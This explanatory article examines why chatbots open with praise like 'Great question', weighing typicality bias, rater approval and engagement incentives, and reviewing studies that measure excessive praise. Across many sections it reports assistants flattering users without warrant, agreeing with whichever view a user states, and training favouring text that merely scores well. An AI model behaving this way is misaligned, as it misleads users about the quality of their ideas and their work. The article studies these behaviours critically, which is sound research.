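# Why Chatbots Open with "Great Question": Typicality Bias, Mode Collapse and the Engagement Explanation

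## The stock compliment and the explanations offered for it

A *praise opener* is a compliment to the user or the question in the first sentence of a chatbot's answer. For example, a user asks a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which file format to use, and the answer begins "Great question!" before it names a format. This example is an illustration rather than a transcript, and comes from *When Your AI Asks How You're Feeling*, an undated newsletter essay on chatbot design.

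In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Are LLMs being prompted/tuned/trained to increase engagement?*, one user lists "Great question!", "That's an insightful question" and "Great follow up!" as typical replies to follow-up questions. The user writes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all replied this way, regardless of how good the question was. Another user had seen the habit only in the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, and a third had never seen it from o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

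The phrase takes up only about a second of a reader's time. Its cause matters more, because the explanations differ on who is responsible and what the remedy should be. Each explanation traces the compliment to a different stage in making an assistant, so readers need to know how developers make one to follow them.

### How developers make a chat assistant

Developers build a chatbot from a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and repeated draws from those probabilities produce sentences. Such a model does not reliably answer questions. Aalto University's course page *Instruction tuning and RLHF* explains that an early base model might respond to a question with more questions of the same sort. This can happen because a text that starts with a question may plausibly continue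 as a list of questions.

The next step is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train the base model to answer like an assistant, using example conversations where each request gets a suitable answer. The examples also set much of the tone. If the people who wrote them often opened with a compliment, the model can learn to do the same at this stage, before anyone has rated its answers.

Developers then collect *preference data* by recording which of two or more answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. The rater may be a paid contractor or a user of the product, though some developers use another model. Since people cannot read every answer that further training will produce, developers use these records to train a *reward model*, which scores answers as the raters would. The records usually include the rater's choice but not the reason for it. If the winning answers were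 more accurate and also tended to open with a compliment, the reward model may give higher scores for accuracy, for compliments, or for both.

In *preference tuning*, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates the raters, so training can reinforce nonsensical text that happens to score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a set of study notes, describes the usual safeguard, which is a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised fine-tuned model, known as the *reference model*. Because of this penalty, among answers that score alike, the tuned assistant is still more likely to give those the reference model was more likely to give, including any that contain stock phrases. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the rated pairs without a separate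 reward model, but they also keep the assistant close to a reference model.

Developers can also introduce a compliment after training by asking for warmth in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a Center for Democracy & Technology report by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), lists training data, fine-tuning objectives, reinforcement learning and system prompts among the choices that shape what a user reads. For a proprietary model, outsiders seldom know which of these produced a given habit. Someone replying in the forum thread admits this too.

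### Familiar wording and lost variety

*Typicality bias* is the tendency of raters to prefer more familiar, predictable text when answers are otherwise equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Verbalized Sampling*, based on older findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have often encountered and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They then looked for the bias in rating data. Even a careful rater can have it, because the rater must choose between two sound answers and the more conventional one reads more smoothly.

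In *mode collapse*, a model keeps giving one or a few of the many answers it could give. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a user who asks for a joke about coffee five times and each time gets the same one, about a coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. Their plain-language account of the work shows Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all producing that joke.

Typicality bias can lead to mode collapse when many answers are about equally good. No single coffee joke is correct, so even a slight preference for the familiar can make a model choose the same one repeatedly. Opening sentences seem similar. An answer about file formats can open by naming the format, restating the question or complimenting the user, and be about equally useful.

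Fine-tuning tends to narrow a model's output, but not always. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave output either less varied or more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the dataset. It distinguishes this from the effect of preference tuning, which earlier studies have found to reduce variety.

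### Praise openers, verbal tics and sycophancy

Complaints about "Great question" often combine several claims that need separate evidence. A praise opener is any compliment that begins an answer, so a reader can identify one from a single answer without knowing whether the compliment was deserved or whether the assistant gives it to everyone.

A *verbal tic* is a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the particular exchange needs. This definition follows *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and public discussion. To identify a tic, an observer has to see the expression recur across comparable exchanges or within a long one. Frequency alone is not enough, since a technical term may need repeating and reassurance may suit a personal disclosure.

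Many tics contain no praise. Language models reuse certain character names when they write fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives "Elara" as typical of Google's Gemma models and "Elias" as typical of some others. Openings can also become tics without flattering anyone. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a test environment for building AI agents, includes a rule that a customer-service agent must not begin more than one response with the same template. Under that rule, "I found the tablet order" and "I found the sneaker order" count as a repetition, as do two refusals that begin "I'm sorry, but".

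*Sycophancy* is agreement, praise or validation that the facts do not warrant. Researchers define its scope differently, and Wu and colleagues cite a review that distinguishes five ways of measuring it. Most of the research concerns agreement, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) treats praise as a separate problem, because a model can praise a user excessively while contradicting them, or agree without praising. The paper defines praise as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performances or products. By this definition, "I understand why you feel that way" validates a feeling but is not praise. "That is a brilliant insight" is praise, and so is "Great question", because the user produced the question.

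Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. Vennemeyer and colleagues judge the praise in a response against the quality of the contribution and the person's expected ability. Warm congratulations suit a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote "Great work!" to a user with the persona of an engineer who had done comparable arithmetic, they judged it excessive. They tested answers and statements for which they had a score or some other estimate of quality. Applying the method to praise openers would first require deciding how good each question was, which is harder.

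A habitual compliment can still be accurate. If a user's question exposes a hidden assumption in a plan, "Great question" is accurate even if the assistant would have opened with the same words for a request about file formats. Flattery also doesn't require a stock phrase. In another of Vennemeyer and colleagues' examples, a user in the role of a therapist offers a shallow moral justification, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes it as an answer "that most people would not arrive at naturally". A search for repeated openings would miss that sentence. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for different evidence for each: phrase counts for surface language and, for sycophancy, a comparison of what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

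Companies also distinguish genuine praise from flattery. When OpenAI made its GPT-5 model warmer, it described "Good question" as a genuine touch and "not flattery", in a statement that a user copied into the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*.

### Three explanations

The *stylistic explanation* attributes praise openers to typicality bias and lost diversity. Raters lean towards familiar wording, preference tuning amplifies that leaning, and one polite phrase replaces other openings. On this account, nobody has to enjoy the compliment, because the phrase is favoured for being conventional, and an equally conventional phrase without praise could have taken its place. The mechanism comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments concern creative writing, simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and synthetic data, so applying it to compliments goes beyond what they tested.

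The *approval explanation* holds that chatbots open with praise because raters or users reward the praise itself. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn't just hyping you up*, Alan Bekker, co-founder of the conversational-agent company eSelf AI, attributes ChatGPT's manner to training on human feedback. He says users tend to "like" overly enthusiastic answers, and the model learns from that. Bekker is not speaking from first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's training, so his account is a hypothesis, though its mechanism is plausible. In the academic literature, *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives a broader version, describing sycophancy in general as an apparently natural side effect of optimising a model for what human raters prefer.

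The *engagement explanation* is that developers choose or keep praise openers because they increase use of the product. *When Your AI Asks How You're Feeling* makes this claim about "Great question!", which it calls "engagement manipulation". Its argument is about incentives and draws on what platforms measure, such as messages per session, session length and how often users return. The essay cites no company document or test about the phrase.

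"The compliment exists to please users" and "it exists to keep them engaged" are claims about different decisions, though people move easily from the first to the second. The approval explanation concerns what raters reward. A contractor who compares two answers and picks the friendlier one can teach an assistant to praise, even if she never opens the product and nobody at the company has looked at a usage figure. The engagement explanation concerns what a company selects for. A company might run a trial, find that users who receive compliments come back more often, and write compliments into the system prompt even though its raters consider them padding. In that case, the company adds the compliments to increase use, and the raters' approval plays no part. Pleasing users also does not always prolong a session, since someone who is happy with a short answer may simply close the window.

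The explanations are harder to tell apart when the raters are the users. A thumbs-up in the product records that someone was pleased, and the company that trains on it may have chosen that signal because pleased users return. Preference tuning can also produce a habit that the company notices only later. If the company then leaves the habit alone because usage is healthy, the word "keep" in the engagement explanation covers that case.

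For the same reason, the label "dark pattern" does not settle the question. The term refers to design that manipulates users against their own interests, and Goedecke, writing about the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more flattering, calls sycophancy the first dark pattern in language models. Joshi and colleagues, however, apply the term based on the effect on users, whether or not anyone intended it. They say that developers can tune a model for engagement, but that manipulative patterns can also emerge without a deliberate choice. Platforms differ in the patterns they exhibit, and they take this as a sign that design choices are often responsible.

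All three explanations can be partly true of the same phrase. Raters might reward a little praise, which would explain why the chatbot opens with a compliment rather than a neutral remark. Typicality bias might then favour the most familiar compliment, which would explain why the wording is so uniform. The company might see that users respond well and keep the phrase, which would explain why it survives in later versions. Cheng, a researcher who found that people preferred a chatbot that affirmed them to one that told them they might be wrong, describes a similar link for sycophancy in general. A report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026) quotes her and her co-authors warning of "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist", since what causes the harm also drives engagement. Such an incentive makes a company more likely to decide to keep flattery, but it does not show that any company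 did.

### What evidence each explanation needs

To support the stylistic explanation, researchers would have to find that raters prefer familiar wording when quality is equal, and that preference tuning narrows the way answers begin. They would also have to find that compliments are among the likelier openings in the reference model, because narrowing strengthens what is already common. The narrowing would have to affect openings in general, since "Great question" recurs across unrelated requests, whereas the coffee joke recurs when the same request is repeated. If it does, chatbots should also have equally fixed opening phrases that contain no praise.

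Testing the approval explanation requires comparing answers that are identical except for the compliment. If the explanation is right, raters should choose the version with praise more often, and the reward model should score it higher. But "Great question" is conventional as well as flattering, so raters might prefer it because it is familiar. A fair control would be a neutral opening that is just as conventional. Contractors who rate other people's conversations may also respond differently from the people being praised.

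The engagement explanation requires evidence that the phrase increases use and that someone at the company chose or kept it for that reason. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists questions to ask companies about their testing, their internal notes and presentations, and the complaints they have received. Such records could show why the phrase was chosen or kept, but the assistant's own explanation could not. When a journalist for Nautilus' *I Asked Claude Why It Won’t Stop Flattering Me* (2026) questioned Claude about flattery, the replies included both the explanation that human raters reward what feels good and the explanation that the industry rewards engagement, along with the caveat that Claude has no access to the reward signals that shaped it.

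## How often assistants open with praise, and how to count it

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users report replies that begin with "Perfect", "Excellent" or "Absolutely phenomenal question". Such reports show that the habit exists, but not how common it is, because people quote the openings that annoyed them and forget the answers that went straight to the point. Measuring how often assistants open with praise requires counting both kinds of reply.

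### Incidence and unwarranted incidence

Wu and colleagues propose two measures. *Incidence* is the share of answers that contain a given phrase, and *unwarranted incidence* is the share of answers that contain the phrase and in which raters judge it out of place.

incidence = answers containing the phrase ÷ all answers

unwarranted incidence = answers in which raters judge the phrase out of place ÷ all answers

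Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers and finds that 120 open with praise. Raters read those 120 alongside the questions and judge the praise unwarranted in 90 of them. The incidence of praise is 12%, and the incidence of unwarranted praise is 9%. The share of praise that is unwarranted is 90 out of 120, or 75%. An assistant that praised only four questions in 1,000, three of them unwarrantedly, would also have a share of 75%, though its users would hardly ever see a praise opener.

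With 1,000 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 12% runs from about 10% to 14%. Ten answers to each of 100 questions would give a less precise estimate, because an assistant tends to open its answers to the same question in the same way.

The researcher also needs a rule for what counts as praise. A word search works for overused vocabulary such as "delve", but a search for "great question" would miss "Absolutely phenomenal question". Searching for more words would add false matches, since "Perfect" may praise the user's idea or merely confirm an instruction, and "Absolutely!" expresses agreement. Having people classify each first sentence takes more work but avoids these errors. It also lets the researcher report how many of the 120 openers share the same wording. If the stylistic explanation is right, one or a few phrases should dominate, so 12% made up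 almost entirely of "Great question" would support it better than 12% spread over fifty different compliments.

Unwarranted incidence also depends on the raters' standards. *Sycophantic Praise* reports that two of its authors agreed at 0.742 on Cohen's kappa when they judged whether praise in 1,000 answers was excessive. On that scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues then gave the task to two American schoolteachers with long classroom experience, who received only a definition of praise. The teachers' agreement with each other was 0.581, and their agreement with the authors averaged 0.454. People can therefore recognise excessive praise without special training, but they differ on when praise becomes excessive.

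### Which humans to compare with

An incidence of 12% can be judged high or low only against a baseline, and Wu and colleagues ask for human baselines that match the setting. A tutor may praise a hesitant pupil's question to keep the pupil asking. A conference speaker may say "great question" out of courtesy, or to gain a few seconds to think. An encyclopedia entry also answers questions, but it contains no compliments because it addresses no one. An assistant that seems effusive compared with an encyclopedia could seem restrained compared with a tutor.

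Research on sycophancy in general shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment that compared chatbots with people on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. One user had left rubbish hanging from a tree branch in a park without bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the user "commendable" for looking for a bin, while a popular human reply said visitors are expected to take their rubbish home. People post on that forum to be judged, and its readers vote for the verdicts they like. The user's friends might have been gentler, and ChatGPT would probably have looked less unusual compared with them.

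The fairest baseline for praise openers would come from people answering the same questions in the same role and language. Wu and colleagues want annotation specific to each language because politeness conventions differ.

### What to record about the assistant

A researcher has to record the exact model version and the date of each answer, because the product name alone does not identify the system that produced it. One ChatGPT user in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* recalls that the April release of GPT-4o "maintained objectivity". That could be true even though a 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering, because OpenAI released several versions under that name.

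How often an assistant opens with praise can depend on its system prompt, which may include instructions to be warm or to avoid compliments. Researchers often query a model through a developer interface with a short prompt of their own, while the public uses an app with the company's prompt, so a count from the interface may not apply to the app. Earlier messages, saved preferences and the user's own instructions can also change how an answer begins.

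Much of the public evidence lacks these details. Wu and colleagues catalogue user reports on current models, along with the limits of each. One report concerns a ChatGPT app whose model the user could not identify, and another discusses a coming Gemini release without testing it. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes a journalist's five-part test for flattery and notes that the model, settings and previous conversations can all affect the results. The journalist removed the effect of old conversations by using a new account, but the article doesn't give the model version, so a later tester could not tell whether a different result came from a different model.

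### The counts that exist

The most detailed figures come from Vennemeyer and colleagues, who measured praise anywhere in an answer. They built 13,200 test cases, each combining a user with a stated or implied background and something that user says. A language model then labelled every sentence of the assistant's answer for praise and its strength. The researchers added up the strengths to get the observed praise and compared the total with an estimate of the praise the user deserved:

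excess praise = observed praise − warranted praise, or zero if the result is negative

To estimate warranted praise, the researchers score the contribution and the user's expected ability from 0 to 1 and take the gap between them. A correct sum scores 1, so the gap is 0.9 for the child, if the child's expected score is 0.1, and 0.05 for the engineer, if the engineer's is 0.95. The researchers convert the gap into an amount of praise using an S-shaped curve fitted to the human judgements. They calculate excess praise separately for the person, the effort and the result, then combine the three in a weighted score.

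The table shows the share of answers that contained excessive praise by this measure. Half of the cases contained only the user's statement, and the other half added "What do you think?"

| Model | All answers | Statement alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

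The halves are equal in size, so the overall rate should be the average of their rates. This holds for three of the models, but for GPT-5.4 the average would be about 11%, so its published figures are inconsistent. All four models gave excessive praise more often when asked for an opinion.

The subject made a much larger difference. Human annotators found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's answers on moral reasoning, but in 2.8% on school arithmetic and none on economics. More than half of the test cases involved moral reasoning or vague statements that only sound profound, so someone who mainly asks about spreadsheets would probably get excessive praise less often than the table's overall rates suggest.

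The arithmetic, chemistry and economics cases also show why all praise and unwarranted praise should be counted separately. GPT-5.4 gave some praise in 55% to 60% of its answers in these cases, depending on the user's expected ability, but the annotators judged almost none of it excessive. Much of the difference is probably because the method counts "That's correct" as faint praise.

Across all subjects, praise increased only weakly with merit. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the cases into tenths by how much praise they warranted. From the lowest tenth to the highest, warranted praise in GPT-5.4's cases rose from 0.04 to 8.12, while the praise it gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The increase in warranted praise depends on the fitted curve, so the exact ratio between the two increases deserves little weight. Even so, the praise changed little from case to case, as one would expect of a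 habit.

None of these rates measures how often assistants open with praise, because they count compliments anywhere in a response. But the method labels individual sentences and the researchers have released their code, so someone could apply it to first sentences alone.

Figures from real conversations have other limits. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. A Claude model rated the conversations on whether Claude pushed back, held its position, spoke frankly and kept praise proportionate. Because the ratings cover whole conversations, they don't give the share of answers affected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counts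 individual messages, and reports that the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of them. Those logs come from people caught in delusional exchanges with chatbots, where one would expect far more flattery than usual.

A researcher could count opening praise directly in public collections of conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, by classifying the first sentence of each answer. The same data would allow a comparison between models. The results would describe the models people were using at the time, and assistants released since could behave differently.

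### Two versions of one paper

Readers may find a rate of praise openers attributed to Wu and colleagues, who first released their paper in April 2026 as a measurement study. They reported 160,000 interactions with eight models in English and Chinese, and ranked the models on an index of verbal tics that included "sycophantic openers". The later version is a review of sources up to 1 October 2026. In it, they say they collected no new model responses and describe comparable measurements for the newest models as sparse.

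The April figures therefore can't be used as findings. The authors withheld the raw responses, citing the providers' terms of service, so outsiders could not recount the openers. The dates are also a problem. The April version lists Claude Opus 4.7 among the models it queried between 1 and 15 March. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a newsletter post by thezvi, dates a full review of the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic's description of the model and its tests, to 20 April. Anthropic also says that its study of conversations from March and April shaped Opus 4.7's training, which is hard to reconcile with a finished model in early March. Early access to a preliminary version might explain the dates, but nobody outside the project can check without the responses.

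The April word list put "Absolutely!" under both sycophantic openers and emphatic affirmations. The word isn't praise, so anyone who reused the list to count praise openers would overcount them.

The two versions share one entry in the online archive, so a citation that omits the version can lead a reader looking for the April numbers to the October text, which no longer presents them as results. The October version's contribution to the study of praise openers is a way to count them.

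### Why a sycophancy score is not a count of openers

Developers publish sycophancy scores that seem to answer the same question. Wu and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic reports automated audits of its models' behaviour. Across about 4,000 investigations of each model, the average sycophancy score on a scale from 1 to 10 was 1.77 for Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5, which suggests that the newer model is slightly less sycophantic under the audit's conditions.

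An average of 1.60 could mean that sycophancy was mild and common, or that it was rare and extreme. The average would be 1.60 if 60% of the investigations scored 2 and the rest scored 1, and almost the same if about 7% scored 10 and the rest scored 1. In either case, a reader couldn't work out how many answers began with a compliment.

Sycophancy scores also combine different kinds of behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, instructs its automated judge to check for disproportionate praise and personal compliments, but also for changes of position without new evidence, reluctance to criticise flawed work, and systematic agreement. The judge then returns a single true-or-false verdict, so an assistant that abandons a correct answer under pressure can receive the same verdict as one that calls an ordinary remark brilliant.

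A developer could thus lower its score by training a model to hold its position, without making "Great question" any less common. It could also remove every praise opener and still have a model that shifts towards the user's view. In a mild example from TechRadar's test, ChatGPT did this without a compliment in either quoted reply. When the journalist said that social media had made people happier, it replied, "I agree with part of that". When the journalist claimed the opposite in a fresh conversation, it replied, "Broadly, yes".

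## Do raters prefer familiar wording?

The stylistic explanation works only if raters have a typicality bias. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues argued that they do, in a paper that the machine-learning conference ICML lists for 2026. They drew on psychology, wrote the bias into an equation, and looked for it in existing ratings.

### The psychology behind the hypothesis

Psychologists call people's liking for what is familiar the *mere-exposure effect*, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968. They use *processing fluency* to explain why people give credit to text that is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues also draw on the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging something more likely when examples come easily to mind, and on *schema congruity theory*. According to that theory, people accept information less critically when it fits a picture they already have.

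All four findings could apply to "Great question". A rater has met the phrase in lectures and interviews, reads it without effort, and may expect a polite reply to start with something similar. Mere exposure and fluency suggest that raters would give a familiar phrase extra credit, whereas schema congruity suggests that they would hardly notice it and so would neither reward nor penalize it.

These findings are also about people in general. A paid rater with written guidelines and facts to check might behave differently, so the hypothesis needs evidence from actual ratings.

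### A reward with a term for familiarity

Zhang and colleagues express the hypothesis as an equation for the reward, the score that stands for a rater's preference:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer to it, and r_true is how well the answer does its task. π_ref(y | x) is the probability the reference model gives to y after x. Its logarithm is negative, and is closer to zero for more likely answers. The weight α sets how much familiarity counts. If α is zero, familiarity makes no difference, and if α is positive, the more likely of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward. The last term, ε, is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt.

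Zhang and colleagues measure typicality with a base model instead of the fine-tuned reference model, because a base model is trained on a vast amount of text and its probabilities therefore reflect how usual the wording is.

A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns rewards into choices:

P(rater prefers answer a to answer b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

If the two answers are equally useful, the difference in reward is α times the difference in log-probability. With an α of 0.57 and a log-probability difference of 0.5, the difference in reward is 0.285, and the rater picks the more probable answer about 57% of the time.

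Research on reading gives some support for using log-probability as a proxy for ease of reading. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes *surprisal theory*, which holds that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its negative log-probability in context. Studies of reading times in several languages support this theory. But the same paper reports that as language models improve, their predictions of reading times get better only up to a point, then get worse. The probabilities of a very capable model may therefore be a poor guide to what a human reader finds easy.

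### The HelpSteer test

The main test uses ratings from *HelpSteer*, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected at the chip company NVIDIA. They had an in-house model write four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. About 200 contractors in the United States then scored the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each answer on its own rather than choosing between two.

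Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness score. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per *token* (a word or part of a word that a model handles as one unit). They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to see whether the difference in this average predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score. They also fitted the model to 28,283 pairs, whether or not the correctness scores matched, and adjusted for the difference in correctness.

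| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Rise in win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 | 28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 | 29 points |

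In all four fits α is well above zero, and for the matched pairs a result this strong would arise by chance less than once in 10^14 tries. The last column shows how much an answer's chance of winning rises as its advantage in log-probability goes from one standard deviation below average to one above. For Llama and the matched pairs, it rises from about 41% to about 59%. The 17 points in the table cover two standard deviations, so moving from an even match to a one-deviation advantage adds about 9 points.

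The adjusted fits give a smaller α but a larger rise in win probability per standard deviation. The odds ratios imply that log-probabilities differ about twice as much within the pairs used for these fits as within the matched pairs, so one standard deviation is a larger difference in log-probability.

Four answers make six possible pairs, so HelpSteer's 37,120 rated answers would give about 55,000 pairs, more than the regression used. Much of the difference is probably ties on helpfulness, which were excluded because the regression needs a winner in each pair. If so, α measures the raters' preference for likelier answers only where they saw some difference in helpfulness, and the likelier answer's advantage across all equally correct pairs would be smaller.

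### Agreement across four datasets

Besides HelpSteer, Zhang and colleagues tested four other datasets: OpenAI's TL;DR, a collection of rated summaries; UltraFeedback; HelpSteer's successor, which *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes; and Skywork Preference. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often each of five base models, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters, gave the preferred answer the higher probability.

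| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Preferred answer more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture | 58.8–61.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these rates as 4 to 12 points above the 50% expected by chance, but the lowest is only 1.6 points above. With 2,500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends about two points either way, so the lowest rate is compatible with raters having no preference for familiar wording.

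Even at a rate of 60%, raters picked the less likely answer in four pairs out of ten. But The Decoder's news article about the research, *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, reports that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answer.

However, raters are too inconsistent for any feature of the text to predict their choices perfectly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small and the task was different, since participants were judging how assistants used stored memories about them. Still, a rate of 58% looks less weak given this inconsistency.

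A bigger problem is that the agreement test does not hold correctness constant. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the preferred answer is usually also the more correct one. A base model may give the correct answer a higher probability just because it has learned many facts. In the version of the paper submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, Zhang and colleagues presented the same percentages as the rate at which base models agree with raters' preferences. That description fits the numbers just as well without assuming that the raters have a bias.

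UltraFeedback cannot directly show a human preference, because GPT-4 supplied its labels. Wang and colleagues had considered using model-generated labels for HelpSteer and found them hard to trust without human checks. Language models used as judges can favor styles that people do not. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and preferred the one with formatting such as headings and bold type 57% of the time. Four of five model judges preferred it more often, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The fifth, GPT-4o, is a later relative of GPT-4 and roughly matched the people. The study had only two human annotators, one of them the paper's first author, so it gives reason for caution about UltraFeedback but does not prove that its labels are off.

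*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that model judges' scores track human scores less closely when the analysis covers only answers that people rated about equally. Some of that drop is expected, because the human scores for those answers vary little. But typicality bias is supposed to decide these near-ties, so GPT-4's verdicts are a weaker guide to human preferences in the cases that matter most for testing the hypothesis.

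### Likelier answers may also be better

The HelpSteer regression avoids some of these problems, because people gave the scores and the matched pairs have equal correctness. But two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One may be clear and the other rambling, and a base model may well give the clear one a higher probability.

HelpSteer includes a score for coherence, which its guidelines define as consistency of content and style, with a logical order and no repetition. Coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, but Zhang and colleagues neither matched their pairs on it nor adjusted for it. Wang and colleagues measured coherence automatically in their own experiments by using a base model's *perplexity*. This is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token, so low perplexity means a high average log-probability. Wang and colleagues had therefore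 interpreted a high average as coherent writing, while Zhang and colleagues interpret it as typical wording.

If raters value coherence and coherent answers are likelier, some of that value ends up in the estimate of α. Roughly,

estimated α ≈ true α + δ · k

where δ is the reward that raters give for a point of coherence, and k is the number of points by which coherence rises with each unit of average log-probability. With invented values of 0.6 for δ and 0.5 for k, coherence would contribute 0.30, about half of the estimate of 0.57. The real contribution may be smaller. Most HelpSteer answers scored well on coherence, with an average of 3.3 out of 4, and matching on correctness may already remove some of the difference. Anyone could check, since NVIDIA released the scores and the regression needs only one more variable.

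The result would still be hard to interpret. If people think text is better when it is easy to read, as research on fluency suggests, raters may give familiar wording higher scores for coherence, and perhaps correctness, as well as for helpfulness. Adjusting for coherence and correctness would then remove part of the bias along with the real difference in quality. A cleaner test would keep an answer's content fixed, reword it to be more or less conventional, and ask people which version they prefer.

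Wang and colleagues deliberately included many HelpSteer prompts that ask the model to summarise, rewrite or extract information from a supplied text, and the average prompt is about 2,500 characters long. Because the regression uses the probability of an answer given its prompt, an answer that stays close to the supplied text can be highly predictable even when its wording is unusual elsewhere. In these cases, a high log-probability may reflect faithfulness to the source, which is often what the user wanted, rather than familiar wording.

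Researchers studied the link between probability and quality long before anyone proposed typicality bias. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes the common assumption that more probable text is more human-like and that people therefore judge it better. On this view, raters who simply recognise good writing would produce a positive α.

That literature also gives a reason to doubt the linear relation that the reward equation requires. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that human ratings of sentences generally rose with likelihood but fell among the likeliest sentences, a pattern it calls the "likelihood trap". *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) likewise found that good text tends to carry about as much information as a model's text does on average, rather than as little as possible.

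*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) relates the quality of human-written creative text to how improbable the text is under a language model, across 64 combinations of model and dataset. Quality peaked at a middling level of improbability in 22 of them, and 28 showed no significant relation. A straight-line fit could still give a positive α if raters penalise clumsy, improbable text but do not reward highly conventional text. Stock phrases are at the conventional end, where these studies give the least reason to expect a reward.

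### What later research adds

Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the HelpSteer regression, with or without coherence. Some later research assumes the result is correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites it as a link between preference data and lost variety, and adds that gathering more data would not remove such effects. That is correct if the bias is real, because adding more raters who share a bias only gives a more precise estimate of that bias.

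Published criticism has focused on other parts of the paper. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the prompting technique that Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy, and found it no better than simply asking for all the answers at once. That result is little evidence about raters, because Zhang and colleagues could be right about the cause even if their remedy is weak.

GX-Chen (2026) argues instead, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that the usual training objective produces mode collapse by itself. If that is right, assistants could settle on a stock phrase even when their raters had no preference for familiar wording, so a narrowing of a model's output does not by itself show that its raters were biased.

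In *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, Ming and Hernandez (2026) compare base models, their assistant versions and human writing across six model families to isolate the vocabulary changes caused by preference tuning. They also ask whether tuning moves models towards a "language of prestige". Prestigious words are not necessarily familiar, so such a shift would suggest that raters reward more than ease of reading. Their measure covers individual words, but a researcher could build a similar comparison for first sentences.

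### An opener's share of the score

None of these tests isolated the first sentence of an answer. The HelpSteer fit also uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the reward equation uses the sum over the whole answer. This difference matters for openers because adding one can lower the sum while raising the average.

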